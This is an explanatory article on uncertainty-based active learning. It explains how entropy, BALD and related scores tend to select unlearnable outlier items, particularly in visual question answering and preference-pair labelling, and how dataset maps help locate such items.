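# Unlearnable Outliers in Uncertainty-Based Data Selection

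## How uncertainty decides which items get labelled

Active learning is a set of machine learning methods that use a model's own predictions to decide which data people should label next. Unlabelled photographs and recordings are easy to collect, but labelling them takes human work and is often the expensive part of building a model. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports that annotating speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording itself. The most common rule is to label the items about which the model is least certain, because a label the model already predicts correctly would change it very little. This rule has greatly reduced the labelling needed for some tasks, but for others, including visual question answering, it has done no better than picking items at random.

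Visual question answering (VQA) means answering a free-form question about an image. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "What is the first word on the black car?", which requires reading text in the image, something the models it tested could not do. Those models choose from a fixed list of answers, 3,130 of them for the main dataset. Suppose a model gives 5% probability to each of twenty words that often appear on cars. Asked what colour the car is, the same model gives 95% to black and 5% to blue. An uncertainty-based rule sends the first question to the annotator and skips the second. The annotator's answer uses up one label from the budget, but the model still cannot read the words on other cars.

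### The labelling loop

In pool-based active learning, the form that matters here, all the unlabelled items are available from the start. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, describe the loop for ecologists with too many camera-trap images, and it runs the same way elsewhere:

1. People label a small seed set, usually a random sample, and a first model trains on it.
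2. That model makes a prediction for every item in the pool, the large collection that still has no labels.
3. An acquisition function turns each prediction into a score, and the highest-scoring items form a batch.
4. Annotators label the batch.
5. The batch joins the labelled set, the model trains again on all the labels so far, and the loop goes back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The seed set matters because it trains the model used to select the first items, and a poor model will select them badly. Selecting one item at a time would make the best use of each label, but a neural network would have to be retrained after every one, so items are selected in batches to reduce computation. Because the scoring rule rates each item on its own, a batch can fill up with near-duplicates.

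Most studies simulate annotation by hiding the labels in an already labelled dataset and revealing each one when the acquisition function selects its item. In *Active Learning for Visual Question Answering*, Lin and Parikh looked up the stored answer instead of asking a person. Karamcheti's group also simulated annotation, using seed sets of 5% to 50% of the pool and retraining the model after each batch of 10%. Simulation lets researchers run many acquisition functions over the same data without paying for new labels. However, it treats every label as available and equally easy to obtain, while McEwen and colleagues point out that an ambiguous recording can take an expert far longer to label than a clear one, and that annotators sometimes have to skip it.

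An acquisition function should be compared with a random baseline, which uses the same pool and the same number of labels but draws the items uniformly at random. Any model improves as labels accumulate, so a rising accuracy curve is no evidence that the function chose well. Only the gap between its curve and the random one measures how much the choice of items helped. That gap can be large. Settles reports that a model classifying posts as baseball or hockey reached an accuracy of 0.810 after 30 labels chosen by uncertainty, against 0.730 after 30 random ones. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, started from 20 labelled images of handwritten digits and added ten at a time. Their best acquisition function reached 5% error with 295 labels, while random choice needed 835.

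Random choice also takes almost no computation, so a slower method has to be more accurate to justify the extra time. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that each cycle of an uncertainty-based method for choosing a language model's training comparisons took about 20 times as long as with random choice. Ties on accuracy are common enough to matter. In a test on hate speech in TikTok data, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found that no acquisition strategy reliably beat random sampling, though entropy, defined below, scored highest in 11 of 12 comparisons by small margins. Settles noted in 2009 that most published results favoured active learning, but added that publication bias might be part of the reason.

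### The acquisition functions

Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to label $y$ for item $x$. The simplest score, least confidence, looks only at the model's top answer:

$$\text{LC}(x) = 1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)$$

Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

$$H[p] = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log_2 p(y \mid x)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one answer and highest when it spreads its probability evenly. The entropy is about 4.3 bits for the question about the word on the car and about 0.3 bits for the question about the car's colour.

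With only two possible labels, least confidence and entropy rank items identically, but with more labels their rankings can differ. For example, a model might split its probability evenly between two answers to one question, and on another give half to one answer and 1% to each of fifty others. Both questions have a least-confidence score of 0.5, but the first has an entropy of 1 bit and the second about 3.8 bits. On a task with thousands of possible answers, entropy therefore tends to favour questions with many unlikely candidate answers.

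Both scores rely on a single set of predictions, and a neural network can be confidently wrong. Gal and colleagues get a spread of predictions out of one network by means of dropout, a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step. Normally dropout stops once training is over. If it stays on, each pass over the same item uses a slightly different network and gives a slightly different prediction $p_t$. Averaging over $T$ passes gives

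$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y \mid x)$$

and the third acquisition function is the entropy of this average, $H[\bar p]$. Karamcheti and colleagues used ten passes; Lin and Parikh typically used fifty.

The fourth, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), subtracts a second term:

$$\text{BALD}(x) = H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H[p_t]$$

This quantity is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the separate predictions. It is large when each pass is confident but their average is uncertain. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) derives it by looking for the item whose label is expected to most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Computing that reduction directly means measuring the entropy of a distribution over all the parameters, before and after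 each possible label, which is usually intractable. But the expected reduction equals the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which is symmetric, so one can measure the entropy of the label instead. For a yes-or-no question, that involves a single probability.

In the digit experiment, least confidence computed on the averaged prediction needed 295 labels to reach 5% error, BALD needed 335, and entropy needed 355. The choice among these scores therefore made little difference on easy data.

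*Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sener and Savarese, 2017) proposed core-set selection, which ignores uncertainty. It treats items as points in the space of the network's internal features and picks a batch that minimises the largest distance from any item to its nearest labelled neighbour.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The term BALD subtracts is easiest to see with two possible labels. In the first case below, every pass gives the first label a probability of 0.5. In the second case, half the passes give the first label 0.9 and half give it 0.1.

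| Predictions | Mean prediction | Entropy of the mean | Mean of the entropies | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

Least confidence and entropy give the same score whether every forward pass predicts 0.5 or half the passes confidently predict one label and half the other, because the mean prediction is 0.5 in both cases. BALD gives the second case a higher score because learning the label would provide strong evidence against half the passes. In the first case, the label would not favour any pass over the others.

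Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) defines aleatoric uncertainty as coming from irreducible randomness in the process that generates the data, and epistemic uncertainty as coming from a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. Entropy measures the total of the two. BALD is meant to isolate the epistemic part, using disagreement between passes as evidence of it. An ensemble of separately trained models can replace the dropout passes. Gleave and Irving used an ensemble and measured disagreement by the variance of its members' probabilities. In the table, that variance would be 0 in the first case and 0.16 in the second.

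Houlsby and colleagues wanted the distinction because a learner that selects by entropy alone can query the same noisy region again and again, since the noise never goes away and the entropy there stays high. Lin and Parikh hoped that BALD would also skip VQA questions whose answers are uncertain but which the model lacks the capacity to capture.

Whether it does so depends on how the passes behave on such a question. If all ten passes spread their probability in the same way over the same twenty words for the black car, they agree, and BALD is 0. If each pass instead puts all its probability on a different word, the mean prediction has an entropy of 3.3 bits and each separate prediction has none, so BALD is 3.3 bits, the most that ten passes can produce. The network is equally unable to read in both cases, but BALD treats the second as a lack of knowledge that a label would help to repair,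 without checking whether this particular model could use the label.

In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) warn that BALD can also favour data of limited relevance, because it rewards information about any of the model's parameters, including those with little effect on the predictions that matter. BatchBALD, a popular variant that scores a whole batch jointly, can still confuse epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty, according to *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025).

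### Comparisons instead of labels

Much of the labelling for language models consists of comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two outputs and marks the better one, which produces a preference pair. Choosing between two summaries is often easier than writing a good one, but large numbers of comparisons still take a long time. Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take more than four years of full-time work, which is why there is interest in choosing carefully which comparisons to label.

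A reward model turns such pairs into a score for each output. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as follows for outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$, with $r$ for the score:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the scores so that the outputs people preferred score higher than the ones they rejected, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred output and $y_l$ the rejected one. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to the score of every output for a prompt would not change the predicted preferences. The standard method then uses reinforcement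 learning to train a language model to produce outputs that score highly.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the language model being trained already defines a score of its own,

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this training began, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the two together. An output scores well if the model has become more likely to produce it than it used to be. The exact reward contains one more term, which is costly to compute, but that term depends only on the prompt and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting $\hat r$ into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss, and the language model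 trains on the preference pairs directly. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) describes this objective as the foundation of modern preference-alignment methods.

A preference pair has two possible labels, so least confidence and entropy rank pairs in the same order, and both peak where the predicted probability is 0.5. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability is 0.5 only when the two scores are equal, since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The entropy falls as the gap between the scores widens, from 1 bit at a gap of 0 to 0.84 at 1, 0.53 at 2 and 0.28 at 3. The same holds for DPO, where the gap is between the two values of $\hat r$. Uncertainty sampling on preference data therefore picks the pairs whose two scores are closest to be labelled.

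Some of those pairs are near-ties, with outputs so close in quality that the annotator's choice is almost a coin flip. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that labels for very similar pairs may be noisy and expensive. Other pairs score as equal only because the model has not yet learned what separates them. An ensemble can in principle distinguish the two kinds. On a near-tie that its members have learned to recognise, each of them should put the gap close to 0. On a pair where half of them put the gap at 2.2 and half at −2.2, their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, as in the second row of the table above. Predicting a preference is a two-label classification of pairs, so BALD carries over unchanged, as Houlsby and colleagues showed for a closely related model of preferences.

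## What makes an item unlearnable, and why uncertainty scores favour it

An item is unlearnable when a given model, trained in a given way on given data, does not learn to predict its label. Learnability therefore depends on the model as well as the item. The models that Karamcheti and colleagues tested could not read the word on the black car, but present-day multimodal models read such words routinely, so the same question is learnable for them. Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized training on points that are learnable*, define a noisy label more strictly, as one that the chosen type of model could not predict even with unlimited training data. They point out that such noise is common even when the labelling involves no randomness. They also count an item as learnable only if the model can learn it without overfitting, so a network that memorises the answer for one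 photograph but fails on similar ones has not learned the item in this sense.

### Five causes and how to test for them

| Cause | Test | Is it permanent? |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong | Label the item again. Does the model now learn it? | No, a correct label removes it |
| The label is random or disputed | Ask several people. Do they agree? | Yes, as long as the task demands a single answer |
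| The input lacks information | Give the annotators more context. Does that settle the answer? | No, if the model can have the context too |
| The model lacks a capability | Train a larger or different model. Does it learn the item? | Only for this model |
| There are too few similar examples | Label more of them. Do the model's predictions improve? | No, more labels remove it |

A sensible first step in diagnosing an unlearnable item is to have several people label it independently. If they agree on an answer that differs from the stored label, the stored label is wrong. If they disagree, more context may bring them to agree, and if it does not, the question has no single answer. If they agree with the stored label but the model still cannot predict it, the problem lies in the model or its training data.

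Wrong labels are the most familiar of these causes, but a wrong label cannot directly raise an item's uncertainty score, because the item is scored before anyone labels it. Methods that rank labelled items by the model's error are much more exposed to wrong labels. When Mindermann and colleagues corrupted 10% of the labels in three image datasets, the highest-error items were overwhelmingly corrupted ones, and training on them severely reduced accuracy. Uncertainty sampling would collect extra wrong labels only if annotators made more mistakes on items with high uncertainty scores.

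Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, simulated labelling errors on three small two-class datasets of tumour measurements, banknotes and telescope readings. Each run started with 20 clean labels and added 100 more. When all labels were clean, uncertainty sampling beat random choice by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points of balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the two classes) over the whole learning curve. Uy then flipped up to 30% of the labels, either evenly or mainly on hard cases. On the tumour data, errors on hard cases reduced the advantage by 0.8 to 1.3 points more than evenly spread errors did, at six of the eight noise rates. The other two datasets showed no such effect, and the average advantage over random choice stayed positive on all three. The datasets were simple and the errors were synthetic. For VQA, Karamcheti and colleagues judge that labelling errors are too rare to explain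 how many items their models failed to learn.

Disagreement among annotators is far more common in visual question answering. Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019), in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, asked crowd workers to choose from nine reasons why ten people had given differing answers to each of about 45,000 visual questions. At least two of five workers chose ambiguity for 81.3% of the questions, differing levels of detail ("plane" and "Boeing") for 72.9%, synonyms for 68.3%, and careless answering for only about 1.1%. The figures overlap because most questions had several reasons.

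Much of this disagreement is not random, and merging synonyms would remove some of it. Other questions have several good answers. When asked "Where are the baby elephants?", people replied that the elephants were on the right, on the grass, or next to their parents. *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2022) attributes the ambiguities it studied in visual questions more often to the wording than to the annotators' background knowledge, which suggests that rewording could settle many of them. Without rewording, a model that must pick one answer from a list will keep dividing its probability among the good answers, however many labels it receives.

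Sometimes the wording is clear but the input is poor. In a study by Bhattacharya and colleagues, workers cited a poor image as a problem for 23.8% of the questions that blind people had asked about their own phone photographs, but for only 2.6% of those from a standard VQA dataset. A better photograph would resolve many of these cases. It would not help with a question like "What is on the shelf?", which GQA, a VQA dataset with computer-generated questions, includes for a good image of a shelf that holds several objects. The question does not specify which object the answer should name.

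When an item is unlearnable because the model lacks a capability, people can usually still answer it easily. Karamcheti and colleagues found groups of questions that require reading text in images, outside knowledge (such as "What is the symbol on the hood often associated with?"), or several steps of reasoning to work out which object the question is about. Their models did not learn to answer these questions from more labels of the same kind.

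It can be hard to tell whether a model lacks a capability or has seen too few examples. One test is to train it on increasing numbers of similar labelled items and measure its accuracy on others of the same kind. If accuracy rises, examples were scarce, but if it stays flat, the model probably lacks something that labels cannot supply. Switching to a larger model is a less clear test, because large models have usually also trained on more data and may have seen more similar examples.

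The division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not cover all five causes. A coin-flip label is aleatoric and a shortage of examples is epistemic, but a missing capability is neither, because the correct answer is not random but more data will not help this model find it.

### Isolated outliers, collective outliers and rare items

A global outlier is a single item that deviates from all the rest, often because of a labelling error. Collective outliers deviate as a group. Each one may look ordinary by itself, and the group is often a separate subproblem within the larger task, such as reading text in VQA. A global outlier can waste one label from the budget, while a large group of collective outliers can waste thousands.

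Rare but learnable items also form small groups that stand apart from the rest of the pool. Active learning should be good at finding them, because random selection would seldom pick them and labelling one helps the model learn the others. Before labelling, though, they can look exactly like a group the model will never learn. Karamcheti and colleagues class the instruction "Go to the grandfather clock", from a building-navigation task, as a collective outlier because such clocks are rare. But if a few dozen labelled clocks would teach the system to recognise them, a selector would be wrong to avoid them.

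### Why uncertainty sampling keeps choosing them

The argument that uncertainty sampling wastes its budget on collective outliers has four steps:

1. The model remains uncertain about items it cannot learn.
2. The acquisition function ranks items by uncertainty, so it puts these near the top.
3. Labelling one of them does not make the model more certain about similar items.
4. The pool contains many similar items, so they fill the next batch too.

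Suppose a pool of 1,000 items contains 270 that the model cannot learn. Early on, the model is uncertain about all 270 and about half of the other 730, so 43% of the uncertain items are unlearnable. As it learns most of the rest of the task, it remains uncertain about the 270 but about only 73 of the learnable items. This raises the unlearnable share to 79%, ignoring the few items that have left the pool in the meantime.

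Each step can fail. A model can be confident about items it gets wrong. A VQA model that cannot read might answer "stop" with high confidence whenever a question mentions a sign, and uncertainty sampling would skip those questions. This can also happen with items the model could learn. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that tells water birds from land birds by the background of the photograph. In the paper's two-dimensional simulation of such a false cue, a classifier was confidently wrong over a large region. Uncertainty sampling ignored that region and chose uncertain points that the classifier already got right. The tutorial slides *active learning* describe a learner that always queries the point nearest its boundary and settles at 5% error, even with unlimited labels, although 2.5% is achievable.

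A selector can also skip the most uncertain items. *Sample-efficient end-to-end Optical Music Recognition through Active Learning* (2026), which trains models to read sheet music, tries items whose uncertainty is near the average or at a quartile, partly to avoid outliers. This helps if the unlearnable items are concentrated at the very top of the ranking, but it also excludes the most uncertain items that the model could have learned.

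Memorisation complicates the third step. A large network can memorise the label of an item it does not understand. This does not affect selection by itself, since the labelled item has already left the pool, but it matters if it changes the model's predictions on similar items. After learning "taxi" for one black car, the model might confidently answer "taxi" for every other one. The selector would then stop choosing such questions, even though the model still could not read.

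The last step fails for global outliers. Once an annotator has labelled an isolated item, the pool contains nothing like it to choose next.

### Why disagreement does not solve the problem

BALD should at least avoid items whose labels are random, because its score falls to 0 once every version of the model predicts 0.5. Houlsby and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. BALD did well, while selection by entropy did poorly. Committees of models that vote on the label also did poorly, because a vote records each model's predicted label but not its confidence.

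According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), items are most informative when plausible models differ on which label is most likely, while items on which they all agree add little. Selecting items by disagreement works if the label favours the models that predicted it for a reason that also applies to other items.

That link can fail when the model lacks a necessary capability. In the earlier example, ten dropout passes each confidently guess a different word on the black car, for a BALD score of 3.3 bits. Suppose the annotator answers "taxi". The label agrees with one pass and contradicts the other nine, so by BALD's calculation it provides all 3.3 bits of information about the parameters. But the pass that guessed "taxi" had not read the word either, and it has no better chance on the next car. After retraining, ten new passes can again make ten different guesses,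 and the next car scores 3.3 bits too. BALD's calculation assumes that some setting of the parameters describes the data well. If none does, the label can narrow down the parameters without improving the predictions.

Karamcheti and colleagues similarly argue that BALD chose collective outliers in their experiments because the model's confidence on them was low but varied a lot. They also describe a vicious cycle in core-set selection, which picks these items because they lie far from everything labelled so far. The network fails to form useful internal features for them, so similar items continue to look unfamiliar.

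BALD favours unhelpful items more strongly in some cases than in others. Mindermann and colleagues mixed 20% white-noise images into a dataset of handwritten digits. After a warm-up period, about 20% of the images BALD selected were white noise, the same share as under random selection.

Disagreement can also be a poor measure of what a model has yet to learn. Gleave and Irving trained ensembles on labels generated by another model, so they knew the true probability of each label and could calculate each ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match. Gleave and Irving suspect the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. Such similar members can agree on a wrong answer, and BALD would then skip an item the model could have learned from.

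### What unlearnable items cost

A selector that spends labels on unlearnable items can still come out ahead if its remaining choices are good enough. The figures here are illustrative, although 27% is close to the share of such items that Karamcheti and colleagues found in a VQA dataset. If 27% of a pool is unlearnable, 100 random labels include about 73 useful ones. If 80% of a selector's choices are unlearnable, its 100 labels include only 20 useful ones, so each has to be worth 73/20, or about 3.65, times as much as a useful random label for the two methods to tie. In general, with a share $u$ of unlearnable items in the pool and a share $q$ among the selector's choices, the break-even value is

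$$\frac{1-u}{1-q}$$

With $u$ at 27%, it is 1.46 when half the choices are unlearnable and 7.3 when 90% are.

An advantage of 3.65 is large even among active learning's successes. In the digit experiment of Gal and colleagues, each label chosen by the best acquisition function was as useful as about 2.8 random ones. A selector whose useful labels had that advantage would break even with random selection if about 74% of its choices were unlearnable, and would do worse at 80%.

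The calculation treats a label on an unlearnable item as worthless. If such a label were worth a tenth of a useful random one, the break-even value at 80% would fall from 3.65 to about 3.4. If it harmed the model, the break-even value would rise.

A selector that favours unlearnable items falls furthest behind random choice early on. If a pool of 1,000 items contains 270 unlearnable ones and the selector uses 80% of its labels on them, it runs out of them after about 340 labels. By then it has collected about 70 useful labels, against about 250 for random choice. All its later choices are useful, so it catches up by the time the whole pool is labelled, but people use active learning because they cannot afford to label the whole pool.

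### Density weighting, an older remedy

Researchers knew that active learning could pick outliers long before anyone tried it on VQA. *Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification* (McCallum and Nigam, 1998) selected documents using both the disagreement within a committee of models and the estimated density of the pool around each document. Combined with other changes to the method, this reduced the number of labels needed to less than two-thirds of what earlier committee methods required.

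*Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction* (Roy and McCallum, 2001) argues that uncertainty sampling often fails because it selects outliers whose labels do not help with most of the test data. Committees can also fail by ruling out parameter settings that have no effect on the error rate.

Roy and McCallum regarded density as a rough heuristic and proposed estimating the benefit of each label directly. For each candidate and each label it could have, their method adds the pair to the training set, retrains the model and estimates the remaining error on the rest of the pool. It averages these estimates, weighted by the current model's probability for each label, and queries the candidate with the lowest average. On posts from two computing newsgroups, this reached 77.2% accuracy after 16 queries, while a density-weighted committee needed 68 queries. The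 method was practical because their word-count classifier could be retrained almost instantly, which a neural network cannot. The method also estimates error from the model's own uncertainty, so it would count a label as an improvement even if that label made the model confidently wrong about every black car.

Density weighting became a general formula in *An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (Settles and Craven, 2008). The paper illustrates the problem with an item that lies exactly on a classifier's boundary but far from all the others. Uncertainty sampling picks it, although labelling an item in a more crowded area would say more about the data as a whole. The proposed score multiplies an item's uncertainty by its average similarity to the $U$ items in the pool:

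$$\text{ID}(x) = H(x) \times \left(\frac{1}{U}\sum_{u=1}^{U} \text{sim}(x, x_u)\right)^{\beta}$$

Here $H(x)$ is the entropy over all possible labellings of a text, and $\beta$ sets how much density counts. Settles and Craven used $\beta = 1$ and compared methods on eight datasets for tasks such as finding the names of people or genes in text. Each run collected up to 150 labels and was scored by the area under its learning curve, with a maximum of 150. Density weighting averaged 92.2, plain entropy 91.4 and random choice 83.1. Density weighting beat plain entropy on six of the eight datasets, but its average gain of 0.8 was small next to plain entropy's gain of 8.3 over random choice, so outliers can have done only limited damage to uncertainty sampling on these tasks.

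The formula works against isolated outliers, but much less well against a large group of similar ones. Suppose an isolated outlier has an entropy of 4 bits and an average similarity of 0.1 to the pool, while a typical learnable item has 2 bits and 0.38. Their scores are 0.4 and 0.76, so the learnable item ranks higher, as it should. Now suppose that 27% of the pool consists of questions about text that the model cannot learn, with a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.2 to everything else. Their average similarity is 0.27 × 0.9 + 0.73 × 0.2, or about 0.39, close to that of the learnable item. With 4 bits of entropy each, they score about 1.56 and fill the batch. Density weighting penalises items that are unlike the rest of the pool, so it does little to exclude these questions, each of which closely resembles more than a quarter of the pool.

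## Dataset maps: finding unlearnable items from a model's training history

An item's similarity to the rest of the pool does not show whether a model will learn it. Once people have labelled the items, however, one can train the model and see which labels it learns to predict. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) turned this check into a dataset map, which plots each item by how the model's predictions for it developed during training. Karamcheti and colleagues later used such maps to examine the items their acquisition functions had selected.

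### Drawing the map

Training usually takes several epochs, or passes over the whole training set. At the end of each epoch $e$, one records the probability $p_e(y_i^* \mid x_i)$ that the model gives to the correct label $y_i^*$ of item $x_i$. True-label confidence is the mean of these probabilities over $E$ epochs, and variability is their standard deviation:

$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i^* \mid x_i) \qquad\quad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(p_e(y_i^* \mid x_i) - \hat\mu_i\big)^2}$$

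Correctness, a coarser measure, is the fraction of epochs in which the model's top answer is the correct label. The table gives all three measures for items with two possible labels. A tie, where each label has probability 0.5, counts as wrong.

| Probability of the correct label, epochs 1 to 5 | True-label confidence | Variability | Correctness | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 1.0 | Easy to learn |
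| 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.4 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0 | Hard to learn |

The map has variability on the horizontal axis and true-label confidence on the vertical axis. Easy-to-learn items lie at the top left, hard-to-learn items at the bottom left and ambiguous items on the right. "Ambiguous" refers to the model's changing predictions, so even a clear question can be ambiguous on the map. Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped four text datasets with RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, and found that most items in each were easy to learn.

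The points form a bell shape lying on its side, partly because variability can never exceed $\sqrt{\hat\mu_i(1-\hat\mu_i)}$, as Qin, Qin and colleagues (2026) note in *Hidden Cartographer*. This limit is 0.22 at a confidence of 0.05 and almost 0.5 at 0.54, so an item with very low confidence cannot lie far to the right.

The coordinates also leave out the order of the epochs. If the values in the second row of the table were rearranged as 0.20, 0.30, 0.50, 0.80, 0.90, they would describe an item that the model learned steadily, but its position on the map would stay the same. Vassef, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2025), in *SOI Matters*, take the order into account by sorting items into six groups, which separate items the model learns late from items it learns, forgets and learns again.

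### What the regions contain

Many hard-to-learn items have wrong labels. SNLI, one of the four datasets, contains about 550,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In one hard-to-learn pair, the first sentence describes a group of men driving a blue car and the second describes one woman driving it. The pair is wrongly labeled as one in which the second sentence follows from the first.

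Swayamdipta and colleagues tested whether wrong labels cause low confidence on WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 sentences, each with a blank to fill from two options. They flipped 1% of the labels, choosing items from the easy-to-learn region because these were unlikely to be wrong already, and retrained the model. Confidence fell on the flipped items, and some also became more variable. Wrong labels therefore lower confidence, but most cases of low confidence might still have other causes.

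To check the reverse direction, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell flipped items from clean ones by true-label confidence alone. It separated them perfectly on a test set, while a classifier using only variability did much worse. The confidence classifier was then run on the original labels, where it flagged 31 WinoGrande items and about 15,000 SNLI pairs. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the stored labels or the classifier's output. On WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged items were mislabelled or too ambiguous for a single answer, compared with 13% of the others. On SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%.

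So the flagged items are a good place to look for bad labels. But between a quarter and a third of them had clear, correct labels, so the model failed to learn those for some other reason.

Swayamdipta and colleagues also compared true-label confidence with agreement among annotators. For the part of SNLI with five labels per pair, they measured how often each annotator agreed with the majority of the other four. Agreement was high for items with high confidence and often low for items with low confidence. Among items with similar confidence, variability added little information about agreement.

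Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, measured disagreement as the entropy of 100 labels per item and compared it with the model's average loss on the item during training. This loss ranks items in almost exactly the reverse order of true-label confidence. The rank correlation between entropy and loss was positive in all 25 combinations of model, dataset and training method, but ranged from only 0.06 to 0.43. Only 33% of the most disputed items fell in the hard-to-learn region, so searching there for disputed items would miss most of them.

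### Training on one region at a time

A model trained only on hard-to-learn items should do badly if those items are useless. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large from scratch on different thirds of WinoGrande and measured its accuracy on WinoGrande's validation set and on the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older collection of similar problems. They chose one third by uncertainty sampling, using a model trained on a random 1% of the data.

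| Training data | WinoGrande validation (%) | Winograd Schema Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| Third chosen by uncertainty | 75.7 | 85.7 |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| Ambiguous third | 78.7 | 87.6 |

The hard-to-learn third beat the random third by 4.6 points on WinoGrande, and on the older collection it beat even the full dataset. Uncertainty sampling also beat random choice.

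These results do not contradict the argument that unlearnable items waste labels, because the hard-to-learn third is much broader than the set of unlearnable items. It consists of the roughly 13,500 items with the lowest confidence, including many that the model learned late or only partly. If we take the relabelled sample at face value, about 13% of WinoGrande, or 5,300 items, was mislabelled or ambiguous to people. Even if all of those items were in the hard-to-learn third, they would make up only about 40% of it.

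The benefit was smaller or absent elsewhere. Accuracy on SNLI's test set was 91.8% with the hard-to-learn third and 91.3% with a random third. On the matched validation set of MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied sources, accuracy was 89.5% with the hard-to-learn third and 89.8% with a random third.

A small replication on SNLI, Bishnu and Gondoputro's *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (2022), instead found that training on hard-to-learn items greatly reduced accuracy. DistilRoBERTa, a smaller relative of RoBERTa, reached a test accuracy of 58.6% when trained on the hard-to-learn third, against 87.9% for a random third and 88.9% for the ambiguous third. Replacing half of the hard-to-learn items with easy ones raised accuracy only to 60.0%. Bishnu and Gondoputro suspect wrong labels, but Swayamdipta and colleagues also used SNLI, so its label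 errors alone cannot explain why the two studies' results differ so much. The smaller model may have been less able to learn from the difficult items. The gap may also reflect that Swayamdipta and colleagues tuned the training settings for each subset and, on SNLI, reported the best of three runs.

When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only ambiguous items from WinoGrande, it performed at chance level if those items made up 17% of the full dataset or less, even after several restarts. Training on random subsets failed only at 1%. Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset with easy-to-learn items raised accuracy above that of a model trained on a random 17%, but replacing too many lowered it again. A selector that takes only difficult items can therefore fail even when the model could learn them with easier items mixed in.

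### What a map leaves open

Plotting a dataset map requires labeling every item and training the model on all of them. Choosing a third of WinoGrande from a map saves training time in later runs but doesn't reduce annotation. Methods such as Cartography Active Learning try to predict an item's region of the map before anyone labels it.

An item's position on the map also depends on the model. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that similar models produce similar maps overall but can place the same item in different regions. Positions also vary with the random starting point, even when the model is the same. Across five runs on WinoGrande, the average correlation was at least 0.75 for both confidence and variability, so many items could still change position between runs.

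The training method can also affect how an item's loss changes during training. Steele compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The loss on the most disputed items rose during training under LoRA but fell under full fine-tuning. Training on the full distribution of annotators' answers instead of the majority label did not remove the rise, so a doubtful majority label was not the cause.

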